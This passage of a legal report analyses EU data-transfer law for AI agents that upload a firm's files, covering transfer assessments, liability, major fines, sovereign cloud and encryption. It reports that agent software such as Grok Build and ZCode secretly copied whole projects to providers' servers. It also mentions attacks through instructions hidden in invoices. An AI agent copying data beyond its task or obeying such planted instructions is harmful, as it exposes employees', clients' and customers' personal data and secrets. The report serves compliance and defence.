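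A simplified example with invented figures shows how such a calculation can work. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an agency wants the Lyon firm's files in a given year, a 20 per cent chance that the provider still has them, and a 50 per cent chance that the provider fails to block the demand. The probability of access is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 per cent. If the agent software has made a permanent copy without the firm's knowledge, the second figure rises to 100 per cent and the probability of access to 5 per cent, five times the firm's estimate.

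The Austrian data protection authority considers whether the law permits government access to data, however unlikely that access may be. It took this position in two decisions on Google Analytics, a tool that measures website visits. The law firm Hunton reports in *Austrian DPA Finds Data Transfers Resulting from Analytics Cookie Use to Be in Violation of GDPR Data Transfer Requirements* (2022) that in the first decision, from December 2021, the authority rejected the argument that the risk was low because US agencies were unlikely to request the data.

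The second decision, from April 2022, concerned a website for comparing consumer products. The EDPB's *Summary Final Decision Art 60* (2025) explains that the site had sent a visitor's data to Google in the United States under SCCs. Google published transparency reports and could anonymise the visitor's IP address, but only after receiving the data. The authority found that these measures did not close the gaps in legal protection the Court identified in *Schrems II*. It also rejected Google's request for a risk-based approach, saying that the GDPR contains no such principle for transfers. The authority found a violation but did not order the site to stop, because the site had already removed Google's tool.

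noyb, which brought the complaints, argues that every transfer route has to provide essentially equivalent protection. If SCCs allowed a company to accept a risk that the Commission could not accept in an adequacy decision, they would offer a lower standard by another route.

In *The “Zero Risk” Fallacy*, Christakis (2024) criticises the Austrian decisions and calls it a misconception that transfers must be essentially free of risk. The British law firm Stevens & Bolton objects in *Is the Austrian DPA's latest Google Analytics decision a cause for pause* that the entire GDPR is based on risk. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch has a more careful objection. It agrees that an organisation's good procedures can't excuse an unlawful transfer, although they may reduce the penalty. But it considers a transfer unlawful only if the exporter has a serious reason to fear that the problematic law will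 affect the particular data being transferred.

This is close to the wording of the EDPB's recommendations, which don't fully support either side. The EDPB lets exporters show that authorities don't apply a law to a certain kind of data, which the Austrian decisions barely allow. But the EDPB wants evidence about comparable companies and data, such as court cases and reports by oversight bodies. A percentage built from estimates is weaker evidence, even if it combines 19 of them.

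Such evidence is scarce for AI providers. The EDPB never treats a lack of earlier requests as decisive on its own, and an exporter can use the importer's experience only if the law allows the importer to disclose it. The ranges that OpenAI and Anthropic publish start at zero, so the Lyon firm would struggle to prove that it had no reason to expect a demand.

Unknown uploads are a bigger problem for Rosenthal's approach than for the Austrian one, because the firm has to know what a file contains to estimate an agency's interest in it. The contents hardly matter on the Austrian view, because if the destination country's law is inadequate and the provider can read the text, sending a stationery bill under SCCs is as unlawful as sending the merger client's payroll.

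### One person or 20,000

Anyone who estimates a probability also has to say whose data it refers to. As an invented figure, suppose that for each person in an upload, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a US authority obtains their data, independently of everyone else. For n people, the chance that an authority obtains at least one person's data is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n

This is about 0.2 per cent for the 200 people in the invoices and bank records. For the 20,000 people in the customer database, it is about 18 per cent, rising to 63 per cent over five years. A firm that considers one customer at a time could plausibly write that it has no reason to expect access, but it could hardly write this about the whole database, even though the figure for each customer is the same.

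The assumption of independence fits a case in which authorities look for different customers separately. Under Section 702, an agency would more likely get the whole database through the firm's account, or none of it. In that extreme case, the chance of any access stays at 1 in 100,000 however many names the database contains, but a single order exposes all 20,000 people.

The expected number of people whose data an authority obtains is the same under both assumptions: 0.2 per year for the database and 0.002 for the invoices and bank records. A larger upload therefore makes an incident either more likely or more serious. A TIA that gives only the probability of access for the firm's account would not show the increase in seriousness.

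### Measures, signatures and reviews

If the third step finds that the data would not be adequately protected, the exporter needs supplementary measures. The EDPB says that contractual and organisational measures alone will generally not prevent access by authorities, so the exporter will generally also need technical measures such as encryption. These are hard to use with a model that has to read the text. The CNIL also lists strict and granular access on a need-to-know basis, and an accountant who gives an agent access to the whole folder is not applying that measure.

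If no measure works, the exporter must not start the transfer, or must end it if it has already begun. The importer must then return the data or erase them and prove it. The Lyon firm could ask the provider to delete the 40 invoices, but it would not know to ask the same for a sick note unless it had kept a record of what the agent sent.

The fifth step usually takes little work, because an exporter doesn't need a regulator's permission to add compatible protective clauses to the SCCs. The French form adds an action plan with deadlines, and boxes for the opinions of the people in charge of data protection and information security. In a 12-person firm, one partner may fill in all of these. An employee could then change the transfer the following week by switching on a new connector without asking that partner.

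For the sixth step, the CNIL suggests an early review when the destination's law or practice changes, when the importer can no longer keep its commitments, or when the Commission changes its assessment. An exporter that uses agents should also review the TIA when the software changes. Reviewing it after every update would not be enough, because a provider can use its own server to change the agent's uploads without an update, as xAI did with Grok Build.

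VISCHER argues that regulators demand too much paperwork and that a security audit would protect people better than a transfer impact assessment, since poor security threatens their data more than foreign authorities do. The Grok Build and ZCode cases support this argument, because even a flawless analysis of American or Chinese surveillance law would not have revealed that the programs copied whole projects.

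### Assessing limits instead of files

The Lyon firm can limit the agent's uploads in advance and assess those limits, even though it can't list the uploads themselves. Existing guidance leaves some room for this. The EDPB says an exporter need not repeat its assessment each time it sends the same type of data to the same country, and the CNIL allows one TIA to cover a set of transfers.

The firm could define a class of uploads limited to supplier invoices and bank records that go to one provider in the United States, name at most 200 people, contain no health data and are deleted after 30 days. On the invented figures above, these limits would keep the yearly chance of access to anyone's data at 0.2 per cent instead of 18 per cent. When the agent reached a limit, the software would stop and ask the accountant.

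A separate program has to enforce the limit, because an instruction to the model would not stop a background copy. At the seventeenth invoice, that program would block the agent from searching the whole folder, and the accountant would have to look up the supplier by hand. A tighter limit would make this happen more often, and an agent that stops at every fifth invoice may not be worth using.

A list of approved tools would deal with recipients in the same way. For each service, the firm would record the company, the country, the transfer route and the TIA that covers it. The agent could not send the Polish invoice to a translation service that was not on the list. A list on the office computer would not control services that the provider's server contacts, so the firm would have to switch those off in its account or restrict them by contract.

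A program would apply the TIA at run time by checking, before each request left the office, whether the files belonged to the assessed class, whether the recipient was on the list and whether the TIA was still valid. If the TIA expired on 17 March 2027, uploads would stop that day unless somebody had renewed it. If the Court annulled the DPF, changing one entry would block every transfer that depended on the DPF. This fits the EDPB's demand for sound mechanisms to suspend transfers promptly.

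The checks would sometimes fail, because a program can misclassify a sick note as an ordinary letter. They should also run outside the agent software, because a provider that can remotely turn on background copying could also make it bypass any check inside that software. A checkpoint on the firm's network could inspect the traffic, but it would have to decrypt it first, as cereblab's proxy did.

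Logs would record which file went to which recipient, when, and under which software version. The firm could use them to replace the estimates in its next TIA with facts, and to identify what to have deleted if something went wrong. The logs can't make an earlier upload lawful, because the assessment has to come before the transfer.

The AEPD already recommends approved lists and documented data flows, and Navaie's criticism of one-off paper checks suggests a need for checks during the run. But a regulator that recommends these controls for agents may not accept them in place of a file-by-file description in a TIA. A firm that used them this way would be relying on the general permission to group similar transfers, and a regulator could object that files chosen by an agent are not similar enough. That objection would be weak if the TIA covered supplier invoices and bank records, but much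 stronger if it covered "business documents under 10 MB".

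## Who is liable for an unlawful upload, and what regulators have done

Suppose the agent sends an employee's sick note from the Lyon folder to Virginia, although it wasn't needed to match the invoices. The French regulator, the CNIL, can order the firm to stop such uploads and fine it, and the employee can sue for damages. The GDPR puts the burden of proof on the firm, because its accountability principle requires a controller to follow the rules and be able to demonstrate that it does.

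### Dividing responsibility for the folder

Several parties may share responsibility for an upload, depending on what each of them did.

| Party | Basis of liability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Controller of its own payroll | It opens the whole folder to an agent that needs 40 invoices |
| The accountant | Usually none under the GDPR, unless they use the data for their own purposes | They take the customer list to start a business |
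| The AI provider | Processor that breaks its own duties or the firm's instructions | Its software copies all 6,200 files |
| The translation service | Processor or controller, depending on what it does with the text | It keeps the Polish invoice to train a model |

Under Article 28(10), a provider that copies a folder for its own product development takes on a controller's duties for the copy. It therefore needs a legal basis for processing the files, and it would struggle to find one for a document such as an employee's sick note.

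Under the same article, a firm breaches its own duties as a processor if it brings in an AI company to read a client's files without the client's authorisation. A client who asked for bookkeeping may never have given that authorisation. Even with it, the firm remains fully liable to the client if the AI company fails to protect the data.

The accountant is better protected than the companies, because French employment law generally lets an employer claim compensation from an employee only for gross misconduct committed with intent to harm. The firm could discipline an accountant who ignored a ban on private AI accounts, but it probably couldn't make the accountant cover its losses.

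### Security and the 72 hours

Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk. A folder of sick notes and passport scans needs stronger protection than a folder of stationery bills, and giving an agent access to everything is hard to reconcile with that duty.

If a breach occurs, the provider must tell the firm without undue delay. Suppose the provider reports at 10 a.m. on a Monday that its software has been copying the folder. If the firm has to notify the CNIL about the payroll, it has 72 hours, until 10 a.m. on Thursday. It can send details later if it doesn't yet know which files were copied. For client records, the firm has to alert the clients, who make their own notifications.

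Article 34 also requires the controller to inform the people concerned if the risk to them is high. A firm would probably have to tell an employee whose medical history has gone to an unknown recipient, but it can't know whom to tell unless it can find out which files the software copied.

### Is "the agent did it" a defence?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't be a controller, pay a fine or appear in court. In a 2024 case, Air Canada suggested that its website chatbot, which had given a customer wrong information about fares, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The case wasn't about data protection, but a European court would be unlikely to decide this point differently.

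A stronger version of the defence is that the firm neither wanted the upload nor could have foreseen it. The Court of Justice has considered similar arguments about employees and contractors.

In *GP v juris* (2024), a lawyer kept receiving advertising from a legal database company after objecting to it. The company said an employee had ignored instructions. The Court held that a controller can't escape liability for damages just by blaming a person who acts under its authority, and must prove that its own breach did not cause the damage. The same reasoning should apply when a firm blames a program that it chose and configured.

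In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court held that a regulator may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement, but management need not have known about it. A firm that gives an agent access to a folder full of health data would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the agent opening some of it.

The defence is strongest for a background copy. In a case about a Lithuanian Covid app, also from 2023, the Court held that a regulator can fine a controller for what its processor does on its behalf, unless the processor acts for its own purposes or in a way to which the controller cannot reasonably be considered to have consented. A firm that used Grok Build before cereblab published its traffic analysis could plausibly rely on this exception. The firm would still have to defend its own choices, such as trusting this provider and letting the program reach the payroll.

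An attack through instructions hidden in an invoice falls somewhere in between. The Court has held that a successful attack does not in itself prove that a controller's security was inadequate, but the controller has to show that it was adequate. The AEPD has described this kind of attack in its guidance, so a firm that took no precautions against it would have a weak case.

### Damages and the maximum fine

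Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for financial loss and for non-material harm such as distress. They must prove actual damage, though it need not be serious. If the firm and its provider are both responsible, the employee can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can recover the other's share.

Proving harm from an upload can be difficult. In a case against the electronics chain MediaMarktSaturn, a shop had given one customer's documents to another, who returned them within about half an hour. The Court ruled in 2024 that a purely hypothetical fear of misuse does not prove harm when nobody is shown to have read the data. A provider that deletes a background copy unread could use this ruling against claimants, but its defence would be stronger with better proof than xAI has published about its own deletion.

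Unlawful transfers and breaches of data minimisation fall into the higher band of fines in Article 83, up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the Lyon firm earns €1.5 million a year, its maximum is still €20 million, because 4 per cent of its turnover is only €60,000. The limits are half as high for security failures and late breach notices. Fines must also be proportionate, and the CNIL can't impose more than €20,000 under its simplified procedure for straightforward cases.

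### What the large transfer cases decided

The largest GDPR fine so far is the €1.2 billion that the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) imposed on Meta in May 2023 for data transfers. The DPC supervises Meta, TikTok and many other technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Meta had signed SCCs for sending Facebook users' data to the United States and had added supplementary measures. According to IT Pro's *Meta to fight “unjustified” record $1.3 billion GDPR fine*, the DPC found that these arrangements "did not address the risks to the fundamental rights and freedoms" of users. It ordered Meta to suspend the transfers. The DPC had not wanted to add a fine, but the EDPB, which settles disputes between national regulators, overruled it.

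Two months later, the Data Privacy Framework gave Meta a new legal route for transferring data to the US. Meta's challenge to the fine is still open. In February 2026 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by WhatsApp, that companies can contest the EDPB's binding decisions directly in the EU courts. In *Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions*, Healy and Hunt (2026) expect Meta's action to go ahead as a result.

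The Meta case shows what could happen to users of agents if the Court annulled the DPF over surveillance, even to exporters that had signed SCCs. The EDPB considered Meta's infringement very serious partly because the transfers were systematic, repetitive and continuous. An agent that resends the same files with every request also fits that description, though on a much smaller scale.

In August 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States for more than two years without any valid transfer mechanism. The data included location records, identity documents and, for some drivers, criminal and medical information. Uber had stopped using standard contractual clauses (SCCs) in 2021. It pointed out that the European Commission's new SCCs were not meant for importers already bound by the GDPR, as its American parent was. The regulator held that Uber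 still needed a valid mechanism. Uber called the decision flawed and said it would appeal.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers face the same gap in the clauses, but the Uber decision is a good reason to sign them anyway. In that case, drivers' phones sent their data straight to American servers, and the regulator still treated this as a transfer from Uber's Dutch company to its parent. By that reasoning, an AI provider's Irish company could be the exporter even if the files never pass through Ireland.

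### TikTok and the inadequate assessment

The TikTok case is the closest to the problem of assessing uploads that nobody can list in advance. In May 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) fined the company €530 million over European users' data that staff in China could open remotely. Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025) describes the case as the first transfer case about China and the first about remote access rather than storage.

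TikTok had SCCs, and its own assessment of Chinese law identified anti-terrorism, counter-espionage and other laws that differed materially from European standards. TikTok argued that those laws did not apply to remote access. The DPC found that the company had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" essentially equivalent protection, and fined it €485 million. It fined TikTok another €45 million because its privacy policy did not name China or explain that staff there could open data stored in Singapore and the United States.

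TikTok had also told the DPC throughout the inquiry that it stored no European data in China. In April 2025 it admitted that it had found some there two months earlier. The DPC opened a second inquiry that July (Dissent, 2025, *TikTok Loses First Appeal Against £12.7M ICO Fine*). A firm takes a similar risk if it assures a regulator that its agent sends only invoices without first checking the agent's traffic.

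Ireland's High Court upheld the findings on 3 June 2026. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that TikTok had argued that a controller only needs to satisfy itself that the protection is adequate. The judge replied that if the law requires a prior assessment, "it must be a requirement to carry out an adequate assessment". A regulator can find an infringement by identifying a gap in the exporter's analysis, without doing its own study of the foreign law.

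That makes an agent's TIA easier to attack. The CNIL could point out that the Lyon firm had assessed invoices and bank records but not the health data its agent could also send. It would not need to prove that an American agency might want the firm's sick notes. On transparency, the court agreed that a privacy notice must name the countries where the controller sends data, and a firm can't name the country of a translation service that its agent hasn't chosen yet.

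The court did find two errors in the DPC's decision. The regulator had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, and it had not explained why TikTok's new privacy measures, called Project Clover, made no difference to the remedy. The court therefore set aside the corrective orders and sent the question back to the DPC. TikTok can continue the transfers in the meantime (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*). The transfers had never stopped, and RTÉ reported in April that the Supreme Court had kept the High Court's stay on the ban. The High Court had granted the stay because the risk to users was limited and temporary, while the harm to TikTok was nearly impossible to quantify.

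Stanciuc writes that TikTok's €530 million fine stands, but the amount is still in dispute. On 29 July, Ireland's High Court referred four questions about the GDPR's rules on fines to the EU Court of Justice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court grants TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*. *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court* (Newman, 2026) explains that the High Court will use the answers to decide the appeal.

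Large fines can take years to collect. Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) puts the DPC's fines at about €4.5 billion in total, of which companies have paid barely €20 million, or 0.4 per cent. Business Recorder attributes the gap to long court challenges. A 12-person firm couldn't afford years of litigation, so a €20,000 fine might affect its behaviour more than the €530 million fine has affected TikTok's.

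### A damages award of €400

Individuals can also win damages for a single transfer. In *Bindl v Commission*, decided on 8 January 2025, a German citizen had registered for an event on a European Commission website using its "Sign in with Facebook" link. The login module caused a transfer to the United States (Wery, 2025, *L'arroseur arrosé*). It sent his IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to Meta in March 2022, when no adequacy decision was in force and the Commission could show no other safeguard. The EU's General Court awarded him €400 because he could not be sure how Meta was processing his data.

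The court held the Commission responsible because it had created the conditions for the transmission by displaying the link, even though it had not sent anything itself. Installing an agent and pointing it at a folder seems to do the same, which supports treating the Lyon firm as the exporter even of files it never meant to send. The analogy is imperfect because the Commission had chosen to display the link, while a firm may not know that its software makes copies.

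If all 20,000 people in the customer database received €400 each, the total would be €8 million. They would probably get much less, because each would have to prove damage and *Bindl* applied the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions. The court also rejected a claim about Amazon's network, partly because one of the disputed connections had gone to a server in Munich. It held that the possibility alone of an American parent company obtaining data from Europe was not a transfer.

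### DeepSeek and companies without a European office

Regulators have also acted against DeepSeek, the Chinese maker of a popular chatbot, which unlike Meta, Uber and TikTok has no European headquarters. In January 2025 the Italian regulator ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company replied that European law did not apply to it. In May Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop its data transfers to China, make them lawful or withdraw its apps from German app stores. When DeepSeek did not comply, Kamp reported the apps to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and left the two companies to decide whether to remove them.

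South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had also passed the text of users' prompts to a cloud company owned by ByteDance. With an agent, that text would include the contents of files.

An app store can remove a phone app, but a programmer can download a command-line agent from almost anywhere. If a provider in China ignores the regulator, the regulator can most easily reach the European business that uploaded the files, such as the Lyon firm if it ran its payroll through a Chinese agent.

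### What regulators have said about agents

No data protection authority appears to have announced a transfer case over an AI agent by early December 2026. The DPC has two inquiries into X that involve Grok models, but one concerns sexualised images and the other concerns training on public posts.

The DPC has begun to act on agents in other ways. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training models on information that an agent called Grok Bot had gathered about third parties. X confirmed it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relies on a report by POLITICO.

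The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents. The DPC told them that this would not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. Some also promised not to train on special category data such as health records. The DPC is still in talks with the companies.

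The statement is about training and doesn't mention transfers, but its concern about third parties applies to both. When someone connects an agent to a mailbox, the people who wrote to them probably don't know that an agent can read their messages. The plumber and the former employee in the Lyon folder probably don't know about the upload either, and people who don't know about an upload can't object to it or complain to a regulator.

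The absence of a transfer case is weak evidence that regulators accept these uploads. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) does part of its work before a product's launch, in voluntary talks that its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) distinguishes from formal inquiries. The DPC also expects more cases involving agents, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). Formal inquiries are slow. The one into TikTok took three years and eight months, and at that pace a case opened when cereblab published its findings in July 2026 would end in March 2030.

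### Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

Deleting an upload may satisfy a data protection regulator without repairing the damage to a company. The price in the client's merger papers may be a trade secret. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information qualifies only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret. If it doesn't qualify, the owner can't use trade secret law against a rival that obtains it.

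Sending the papers to one provider that has promised confidentiality does not make them generally known, so they probably stay secret. The dispute would be about whether their owner took reasonable steps to keep them secret. A rival accused of stealing the price could argue that the owner let an agent send confidential files to outsiders. The client could answer this fairly well if it made the Lyon accounting firm promise confidentiality and did not know about the agent, but less well if it knew the firm ran agents over every file and never objected. The firm's position is weaker still for its own secrets, such as its price calculations, especially if an employee uploaded them through a private account whose terms let the provider train models on them.

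A confidentiality agreement can be easier to break. Many let the recipient share papers only with staff and advisers who need to see them, and an AI provider is neither. Under that wording, the firm breaches the agreement as soon as the agent sends the merger papers, even if nobody at the provider reads them. The client would normally have to prove a loss, unless the agreement sets a fixed penalty, which a French judge can reduce if it is clearly excessive. A valid transfer route is no defence, because the DPF and SCCs cover only personal data.

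### Professional secrecy

French accountants also have a duty of professional secrecy. Disclosing a client's secrets is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison and a €15,000 fine. The offence requires intent, so a hidden background copy should not make the accountant guilty. The disclosure is harder to call unintended if the accountant gives the agent the merger papers knowing that the model runs on another company's servers. The accountant could argue that the provider is only a technical tool, like the company that hosts the firm's email, but the exceptions in the French criminal code don't mention such providers.

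Germany addressed this problem in 2017. Its criminal code now lets professionals disclose secrets to outside service providers as far as the service requires, provided the professionals bind those providers to secrecy. German tax advisers may generally use a provider abroad only if secrets have comparable protection there. A Munich adviser using the same agent would therefore have to consider whether client files have comparable protection in Virginia, given US warrants and secrecy orders.

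## European hosting, encryption and confidential computing

A tax adviser in Munich wouldn't have to compare German secrecy rules with Virginia's if the client files stayed in Germany. Cloud companies sell such arrangements as "sovereign", which can mean storage in Europe, processing in Europe, operation by European staff or ownership outside the United States. Customers can buy some of these without the others, and each solves a different legal problem. None of them reduces how much an agent reads, so the Lyon firm still breaches data minimisation if its agent sends an irrelevant sick note to a server in Paris.

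### Storage and processing in Europe

A provider that offers European storage keeps files and logs on disks in Europe. If nobody outside the EEA can open them, storing them involves no transfer. But if the model runs in Virginia, the agent sends every invoice it opens out of Europe, even though the only lasting copy is in Frankfurt.

European processing solves this by running the model in Europe too, as OpenAI does for approved customers who pay a surcharge. If the Lyon firm bought such a service from a provider's Irish company and nobody outside the EEA had access to the files, its uploads would not be transfers under the EDPB's criteria. The firm would not need the DPF or SCCs for those uploads, so the agent could keep working without interruption if the DPF were annulled. However, US prosecutors could still serve a warrant on an American parent company that controls the files.

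A promise of European processing may also have exceptions. Microsoft's EU Data Boundary commits the company to storing and processing business customers' data in the EU and EFTA, apart from a list of continuing transfers. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, can use Anthropic's models, which Microsoft excludes from the boundary. Microsoft turns these models off by default for customers in the EU, EFTA and the UK, and doesn't offer them in its sovereign clouds.

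Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint has a separate setting for Anthropic's models, and Microsoft turns it on by default for European organisations that joined after 25 March 2026. If the Lyon firm had opened its account in April, the accountant could have sent the invoices outside the boundary by asking Copilot in Excel to match them, even with the main switch off.

The exceptions also change over time, so a customer who checks the list only once can miss later additions. Microsoft's *Change log* shows that the company added Anthropic's models to the list of continuing transfers on 7 January 2026 and several Copilot features on 3 April.

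### Operation by European staff

Data on a server in Frankfurt can still leave Europe when an engineer in Seattle logs in to fix a fault. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which Amazon launched in January 2026, is meant to prevent this. According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the cloud's first region is in Germany and runs separately from AWS's other data centres. Only employees who live and work in the EU control daily operations, including technical support. AWS is gradually moving to a staff of only EU citizens. Any customer, including a 12-person firm, can open an account.

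This arrangement removes the transfers that remote support would cause, but Amazon still owns the German companies that run the service. Their managing directors must act in the interests of the German parent company, a GmbH, but German law lets the shareholders of a GmbH give its directors instructions. The directors may refuse unlawful ones. Three of the five advisory board members are Amazon employees, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*.

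AWS doesn't say that this structure puts customers' data beyond the reach of US law. It points out that the CLOUD Act applies to any provider with operations in the United States, wherever its headquarters are. In its defence, AWS says it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States since 2020, when it began reporting the figure. It also says it can comply with a legal request only if it is technically able to.

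The first argument is about the past and doesn't bind a future judge. It is also unclear whether a US court would find that Amazon controls files that only employees in Germany can open. The second argument is stronger if the technical barrier works, which depends more on the design of the machines than on where the staff live.

### Ownership outside the United States

Mistral, a French company that makes AI models and agents, has no American parent company that US prosecutors could serve with a warrant. If they sent an order to Mistral in Paris, Article 48 of the GDPR would apply.

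European ownership makes a US order harder to enforce but doesn't rule one out. Mistral, a French company, has an office in California, so prosecutors could argue that it has enough contact with the United States for a court there to have jurisdiction. Their case would be weaker than one against a company headquartered in the United States.

The customer also has to check who runs the servers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Mistral's models on their own clouds, and a firm that uses the models there sends its files to an American company. Conversely, S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, runs Google's cloud software in France. In December 2025 it received SecNumCloud, a French security certificate whose rules limit foreign shareholdings. Such a service still depends on Google for software updates, but Google does not hold the customers' files.

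No form of ownership stops an American intelligence agency from breaking into a server in Paris under Executive Order 12333, although that takes more work than sending a directive to an American company.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act and the certification scheme

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would define levels of sovereignty for cloud services. The proposal cites the dominance of three non-European companies, which together control over 70 per cent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered.

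The proposal covers services for the public sector. It has four "Union assurance levels", and the criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) treat location, staff and ownership separately:

| Level | Customer data | Staff | Control from outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the EU, unless the public body requires otherwise | Technical support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Allowed, with a condition on software flaws |
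| 2 | As level 1 | In the EU | Allowed if the provider shows that it has prevented foreign access to the data |
| 3 | As level 1 | EU citizens working in the EU | Not allowed, except for countries the Commission approves |
| 4 | Sensitive data stay in the EU without exception | EU citizens working in the EU | Not allowed, and the provider must also show that no foreign entity controls the software |

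The condition on software flaws could exclude Chinese providers even from the first level. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country has no law requiring it to report security flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021.

An American-owned service like AWS's could aim for level 2. Warso and Irion (2026) criticise this in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, arguing that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European alternatives grow. They also object that the ban on foreign companies using data for AI training covers data "generated by using" the service but does not explicitly cover all customer data, so an invoice that a customer uploads might fall outside it. The list of evidence for auditors is broader because it includes contract terms covering data "processed or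 generated", but that list is only indicative.

The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November and reported that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament want the law to increase Europe's control over essential technologies and help its own industry compete. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026), the sovereignty levels are likely to be one of the main disputes when Parliament and the member states negotiate. Because the Lyon firm is a private buyer, the law would not require it to choose a particular level, but the firm could use the levels to compare providers.

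The EU's cybersecurity certification scheme for cloud services, known as EUCS, is still unfinished. Member states have disagreed over whether it should cover only technical security or also protection from foreign law. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) explains that in January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act under which such schemes would address only technical risks and would stay voluntary unless another law made them compulsory. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity package* says only that work on EUCS "is expected to resume". If the Commission's approach prevails, an EUCS certificate would indicate how well a provider keeps out hackers, but not whether it has to obey an American warrant.

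### Why ordinary encryption doesn't help

Encryption protects a stored file from anyone without the key. A provider that holds the key, as Z.ai did with ZCode's archives, can read the file or disclose it to an authority. If only the customer holds the key, the provider can store the file but can't read it.

In Use Case 1 of its Recommendations 01/2020, the EDPB accepts the second arrangement for backups and other storage that doesn't require readable data. According to the draft text in *Feedback to the EDPB regarding Recommendations 01/2020* (2020), the exporter must keep sole control of the keys or entrust them to a party in the EEA or in a place with an adequacy decision. The Lyon firm could therefore encrypt all 6,200 files and store them with an American company even if the Court annulled the DPF over surveillance.

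An agent can't work with files that stay encrypted. To match an invoice with a payment, the model needs the amount and the supplier's name, and an ordinary model can't get them from encrypted text. This situation falls under the European Data Protection Board's Use Case 6, in which a cloud provider needs data "in the clear" to do its work and the authorities in the recipient country have powers to access it that go beyond what is necessary and proportionate. The board said it was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" for this case. Encrypting the data in transit and in storage isn't enough if the provider has the keys. When the board published its draft in 2020, JD Supra listed this conclusion among the "bitter pills for US-based providers".

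Use Case 6 in the European Data Protection Board's recommendations on data transfers applies only if the destination country's law undermines the protection of the transferred data, so it doesn't forbid uploads to American AI companies while the EU-US Data Privacy Framework (DPF) stands. If the EU Court of Justice annulled the DPF over US surveillance, Use Case 6 would apply to almost every agent that runs on an American provider's servers.

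Many cloud services offer a middle option called customer-managed keys. The provider's systems use the customer's key while they work on the data, and the customer can withdraw it later. Suppose the agent sends a payroll file on 10 March, the provider encrypts it with the firm's key, and the firm withdraws the key on 1 April. A warrant on 8 April would yield only unreadable data, unless the provider had kept a readable copy elsewhere, such as in a log for detecting misuse. A directive that arrived during the session could also expose the text while the model was working on it.

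Fully homomorphic encryption would avoid the problem, because it lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting them. The provider would receive an encrypted invoice and return an encrypted answer, and only the firm could read either. But the calculations are far slower than ordinary ones. In 2025, Moon and colleagues reported that their system THOR took about ten minutes on one graphics chip to process 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, with the language model BERT-base. At that speed, processing the 40 invoices once would take almost seven hours, even if each were that short. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while large current models have hundreds of billions or more. BERT-base also doesn't write text, and a model that does has to repeat much of the calculation for every token it produces.

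### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is much faster because it does decrypt the data, but only inside a part of the machine that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It works in five steps:

1. **Isolation.** The processor sets aside a protected area, often called an enclave, and encrypts its memory. The operating system and the provider's administrators see only encrypted data. Large models run on graphics chips, and Nvidia has built this kind of protection into its chips for AI since the H100.
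2. **Measurement.** When the enclave starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software inside it. Changing even one line of the software produces a different fingerprint.
3. **Remote attestation.** The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer. The customer's software checks the signature, and then checks whether the fingerprint belongs to a version it trusts.
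4. **Key release.** Only if both checks succeed does the customer's software send the data, encrypted so that only this enclave can open them.
5. **Processing.** The enclave decrypts the data, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the customer. A well-designed system then deletes everything.

Apple uses this approach in Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The servers use Apple's own chips and have no tool that lets an administrator log in and look at a request. Apple publishes every version of the server software it puts into service and records each version's fingerprint in a public log that it can add to but not delete from. Before sending a request, the user's device checks that the fingerprint of the server's software is in the log. Apple also routes requests through another company's relay to hide the user's internet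 address, which makes it harder to direct one person's requests to a compromised server.

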